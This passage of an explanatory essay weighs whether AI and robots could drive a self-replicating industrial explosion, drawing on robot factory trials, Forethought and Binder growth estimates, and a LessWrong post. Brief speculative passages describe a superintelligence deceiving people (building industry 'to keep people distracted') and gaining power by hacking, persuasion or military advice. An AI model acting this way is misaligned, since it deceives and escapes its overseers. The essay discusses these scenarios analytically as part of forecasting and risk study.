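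Humanoid robots in car factories also slow down or stop when a part or its position changes, according to the Czech article *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* on Centrum.cz. Renault, which uses 11,000 conventional robots, considers human dexterity and quick decisions irreplaceable. It still plans to increase its humanoids from ten at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later.

People also do most of the work of adapting robots to a factory. At ZhaoFeng, the robots couldn't hold the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil stains, changes in lighting and people walking past made the job harder than it had been in the laboratory. City News Service reports that a general-purpose robot model typically needs tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, and that only about 500,000 suitable hours exist.

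That shortage may not last. If 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record 20 million hours annually, though repetitive work would provide less variety than the total suggests. Robots can also apply what they learn in new places. In September 2026, Figure reported that its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News. A model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9%. But a robot that fails almost half the time is still far from reliable enough to set up a factory.

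### Could narrow skills add up to a whole factory?

Earlier forecasts give some reason for caution. According to Freitas and Merkle, in 1995 Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the AI challenges that would come within reach in 20 years. Nobody is known to have built one by 2015 or since.

However, a replicating factory wouldn't need robots that could do every kind of job. Every copy of the factory could have the same layout, so engineers could train each skill once and load it onto all the robots. Suppose the factory involved 5,000 manual tasks and each took 15,000 practice attempts of 40 seconds. A thousand robots practising day and night would finish in about five weeks. Harder tasks such as wiring would take longer, and engineers would need much more time to set up the training, but they would have to do it only once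 per design.

This approach could probably support a replicating industry that doubled every several years, with people building new sites and handling unusual faults. Doubling every year would be much harder because half the equipment would always be less than a year old, and much of it would be at new sites. To replicate without human help, robots would have to find usable ore, lay foundations, get new plants working and repair faults that nobody had trained them for. A very large collection of narrow skills might be enough, but the factory trials of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence either way, because people prepared the workplaces and stayed to handle exceptions.

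## What would human-level AI or superintelligence add?

Human-level AI could replace the people who still set up, supervise and repair automated factories, so the size of the workforce would no longer limit growth. The estimates in which industry doubles every year or two depend on AI of roughly this level and robots for it to control. They don't depend on superintelligence, which would mostly affect how soon better machines arrived and how well their owner used them against rivals.

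### What the growth estimates assume

Binder assumes human-level AI at a competitive cost, but no AI that far surpasses people by improving itself. The economy he describes grows quickly because it can make more workers, not because those workers are unusually clever.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is less clear on this point. A reply posted under Forethought's note says the estimate assumes plenty of AI at the level of top humans "but nothing stronger". Yet their first figure, a doubling time of about a year, relies on a speed-up from "superhumanly smart and motivated" AI running the factories. Without that speed-up, doubling could take up to two years.

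Both estimates also depend on AI that can do physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. He thinks the robot's body doesn't have to be very good. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch.

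Steering a machine through a camera is a remote job, so if "every remote job" is meant literally, Binder's conclusion follows almost by definition. It doesn't follow from the weaker definitions of AGI mentioned earlier, because an AI could meet those without being able to run a robot.

### Why AI would probably automate thinking first

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. AI companies can train their models on documents, meeting notes and recordings of computer screens, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Work on a computer also avoids most real-world frictions. And AI research, which the companies most want to automate, involves a narrower range of tasks than industry does.

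They also expect AI to improve faster than robots. By their figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI software takes a year or less to become twice as efficient. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given amount of AI work at least every eight months, while robot technology takes one to four years to become twice as efficient.

Copying makes the difference larger, because a company that has trained a good model can immediately run as many copies as its chips allow. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an example that starts with 10 million digital workers. Each year, better software has roughly tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. If AI researchers made three years of such progress in one, the same chips could run 27 times as many workers, or 270 million. By comparison,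 the world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year and might make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots, but only after being converted.

Software alone may not be enough to produce superintelligence, so industrial growth might still begin first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress. Its probability estimates are very rough and ignore regulation and conflict.

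| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress would accelerate from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip designs | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The slowest process is the most likely to keep accelerating, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many chip factories. Software research faces diminishing returns. Forethought's central estimate is that doubling research effort improves software by 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where research effort grows in proportion to software quality, a value of 1.2 means that each doubling of software quality takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and progress soon stalls.

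If software progress stalled, stronger AI would have to wait until new factories could make more chips. 80,000 Hours describes one camp that expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an industrial explosion, and another that expects AI, technology and industry to speed up together over 5 to 20 years.

### People directed by AI

AI could direct manual workers before robots could replace them. Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour, and expect it to be the first stage of an industrial explosion because it needs no progress in robotics. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time. AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Many people whose office work had lost its value would move into manual jobs.

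Forethought's note estimates that all this could raise physical output about tenfold:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10.

The wage evidence for the first factor is weak. American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, so the top of the range is double the bottom, but it is only a third more than the $19.50 a worker in the middle earns. Wages also differ between regions and employers for reasons unrelated to how well people work.

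Studies of people doing the same job are better evidence. In one that the note cites, workers one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a normal distribution, workers three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average, and a second study implies 1.9 times. But only about one worker in 740 is that good, and the estimate depends on AI being able to bring most people to that level. Bringing them to two standard deviations above the mean would give a factor of 1.4, based on the first study.

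One critic objected that output may not follow a normal distribution, because a few workers may be many times better than the rest. Another study in the note's footnotes supports this, finding that workers three standard deviations above the mean were 25 times as productive as the median worker, measured in dollars. But a worker can bring in far more money without making more goods, and AI might not be able to teach whatever makes the best workers exceptional.

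The factor of three for firms comes from papers in which a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Some of that difference presumably comes from better workers, whom the first factor already counts. Binder's allowance for better management, research and computing is much smaller, at about 17%.

Doubling the number of workers wouldn't double output either, because they would have to share the same machines. If labour has an exponent of 0.6, as in the standard growth equation used earlier, twice as many workers produce about 1.5 times as much. Treating better workers as extra labour, Forethought's own factors give

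(2 × 2)^0.6 × 3 ≈ 6.9.

With 1.4 for better workers and 1.17 for better firms, the result is

(1.4 × 2)^0.6 × 1.17 ≈ 2.2.

Even the larger figure would be hard to reach within a few years, as the note suggests. Steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so AI couldn't get much more from them by adding shifts. In Binder's model of the transition, with a half-year construction lag, energy output takes more than six years to quadruple even with free labour. The value of output could rise faster if car factories switched to making robots, which are worth more per kilogram than cars.

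A doubling or tripling therefore seems easier to defend than a tenfold increase. It would still be a very large change, and it could come before robots had replaced many workers. But it would depend on people agreeing to let AI watch and direct them all day. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that raising output this way might reduce workers' freedom.

### AI in late 2026

AI has advanced much further in software and mathematics than in physical work. Binder reports that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and AI systems had begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. He still thought these systems were not close to AGI, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

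AI's effect on the speed of research is harder to estimate, because writing code is only part of the job. If coding took 30% of a researcher's time and AI now did all of it, the researcher could get about 43% more done. 80,000 Hours estimated the actual gain at AI companies at perhaps 3 to 30%, but that estimate predates the models Binder describes.

On the physical side, Binder's examples are robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The factory trials in the previous section mostly involved loading and sorting parts. Davidson and Hadshar predicted this order, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. Binder points out that the methods behind language models also work well for robots, so progress in one area could carry over to the other.

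### How much faster would superintelligence make industry?

Superintelligence could design better machines, but it might still have to learn from making them. In a discussion of the experience curve, one reader of Forethought's note argued that superintelligence would need fewer doublings of production to halve the cost of a robot, because it would need fewer experiments and less practice.

A reply suggested that superintelligent AI might instead learn more from every robot it made, for example ten times as much. This would speed up growth only once, because each later doubling of production would bring the same proportional savings as before. Learning ten times as much is equivalent to 3.3 extra doublings of production. In the middle case of Forethought's estimates, the doubling time halves after every three doublings. A doubling time of one year would therefore drop to about five and a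 half months, then keep halving after every three doublings.

The first reader answered by imagining ten-year-olds whose rich parents paid them to manufacture robots. The reply accepted that the children might never get a robot to work, or might get stuck with a very expensive one, rather than just learning more slowly than engineers. Human engineers could get stuck too, at a point that superintelligence could pass. Science can also replace a lot of trial and error, as when modern engineers build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt. Nobody has data on how a superintelligence would learn, so the estimate of a one-time halving may be far too low in the long run.

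Physical tests would limit the gain from thinking faster. 80,000 Hours imagines an AI that thinks 60 times as fast as a person. If a new motor takes a person 100 days of thought and 20 days of testing, this AI would finish it in about 22 days, only 5.5 times as fast. Running tests in parallel could save more time but would require more equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think that some technologies may not advance faster until industry has grown enough to supply the equipment for experiments.

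### Replicators before superintelligence

Limited AI might instead help people design a replicator first. *Will we survive if AI solves engineering before deception*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, makes this argument, starting from AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind (2025) had recently announced. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose algorithms, automatic evaluators check them, and the system tries to improve the most promising ones.

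This works only where answers are easy to check. The post argues that good enough physics simulations could make machine designs easy to check too. AI might then design a self-replicating factory before it was able to deceive people or make long-term plans against them. Engineers could inspect the drawings and build the factory one section at a time, so they would not have to trust the AI's intentions as much. A lathe would be easier to check this way than the software that ran the factory.

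IFLScience's *These robots evolved in an AI simulation* describes a small example of designing machines in simulation, in which researchers evolved legged robots in a virtual environment and then built them from modules. But such a robot only has to walk, while a replicator has to make every kind of part it contains. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since helped with electricity grids, disaster prediction and quantum circuits, but people can check answers to those problems without building a new kind of machine.

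In *Will we survive if AI solves engineering before deception*, a reader who used to work in manufacturing describes the kind of fault that simulations miss. A robot loaded parts into a machine tool while a hose washed away the metal shavings. If vibration or a bump from somebody moved the hose to the wrong angle, shavings piled up over several hours until they got in the robot's way. To predict this, a simulation would have to model how the metal breaks, how the coolant carries the pieces and how the cutting edge wears down.

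The post's author suggested testing each design in many simulations that differ from one another as much as they differ from reality. This would help if the real friction were somewhat higher than expected, but not if every simulation left out the shavings. The author gave a 50% chance that people could avoid such omissions in time, and expected to revise this figure.

Engineers could also test real factories, but some faults might appear only after several generations of copying. Testing ten generations would take ten years if each copy took a year, or about one year if each took five weeks, as Feynman hopes the Autofac's would.

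The former manufacturing worker raised the more basic problem that today's humanoid robots may already be good enough mechanically and lack only intelligence and dexterity. In that case, better mechanical designs wouldn't remove the main obstacle. Replicators could come first only if good design made up for limited intelligence, for example with a machine in which shavings couldn't pile up and parts fitted only one way.

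### Would countries still want stronger AI?

The post expresses the hope that replicators would reduce the pressure to build stronger AI, because near-unlimited resources would remove the economic reason for it. But people would still want things that more factories can't supply, such as new medicines, and companies would still want to beat their competitors.

Replicating industry would also make stronger AI easier to build, because it could produce more chips and power stations. Forethought estimates that the energy available on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much chip production. It roughly estimates that this would be enough for about two more advances as large as the one from the language model GPT-3 to GPT-4.

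According to the post, the military pressure will probably continue, because a better-designed replicator could defeat an earlier one. A country that is behind might feel this pressure most. If both sides' factories doubled at the same pace, that country couldn't catch up by building more factories, so superintelligence might look like its best chance.

As a solution, the post proposes a treaty. The country with the first replicators would promise the others a share of the benefits, and the others would agree not to develop their own AI. The post argues that they could trust the promise because a malicious country would have taken over the world instead of negotiating.

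This assumes that the leader could win a war with few losses, but a short lead or a rival's nuclear weapons might make that impossible. A leader that planned to break its promise might therefore negotiate first, to stop its rivals from catching up while it grew. Rivals would find the treaty more convincing if the leader also accepted limits on its own AI or handed over some of the benefits in advance.

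### Could superintelligence win without replicators?

One reader of Forethought's note argued that a strong enough superintelligence wouldn't need an industrial explosion, because by assumption it could do things that seem "entirely magical to us". Another expected software progress alone to produce such an AI on existing chips, though the AI might still build ordinary industry for a year or two, perhaps to keep people distracted.

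80,000 Hours, by contrast, expects an intelligence explosion to fizzle out without robots. It argues that once everyone has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision, another AI chip would earn less than it costs.

The two claims are about different things. 80,000 Hours describes profits, and an AI that had stopped making more money might still be able to win a conflict. The argument from magic assumes its conclusion and gives no reason to think that intelligence could replace experiments, materials or energy.

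A superintelligence could plausibly gain a lot of power without self-replicating machines. It could break into computer systems, advise an army or persuade people to follow its instructions, and use existing factories to make whatever it needed.

The AI's owner would find that power harder to keep if people stopped cooperating. If chips lasted five years, for example, the owner would have to replace a fifth of them every year, which would take miners, power stations and chip factories. Workers could strike or sabotage the equipment. An industry run entirely by robots would remove this dependence on workers, even if it didn't grow.

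Fast replication would matter most if the winner had to outproduce its rivals. If its lead lasted only six months, an industry that doubled every year would be far too slow for this. A superintelligence with so little time would have to win another way or find a much faster method of production. Someone replying under Forethought's note thought there was some chance that AI could skip the robot stage and go straight to atomically precise manufacturing or small-scale biotechnology. The AI's owner would then need far fewer ordinary factories, but someone would still have to make the first tiny machines with existing equipment.
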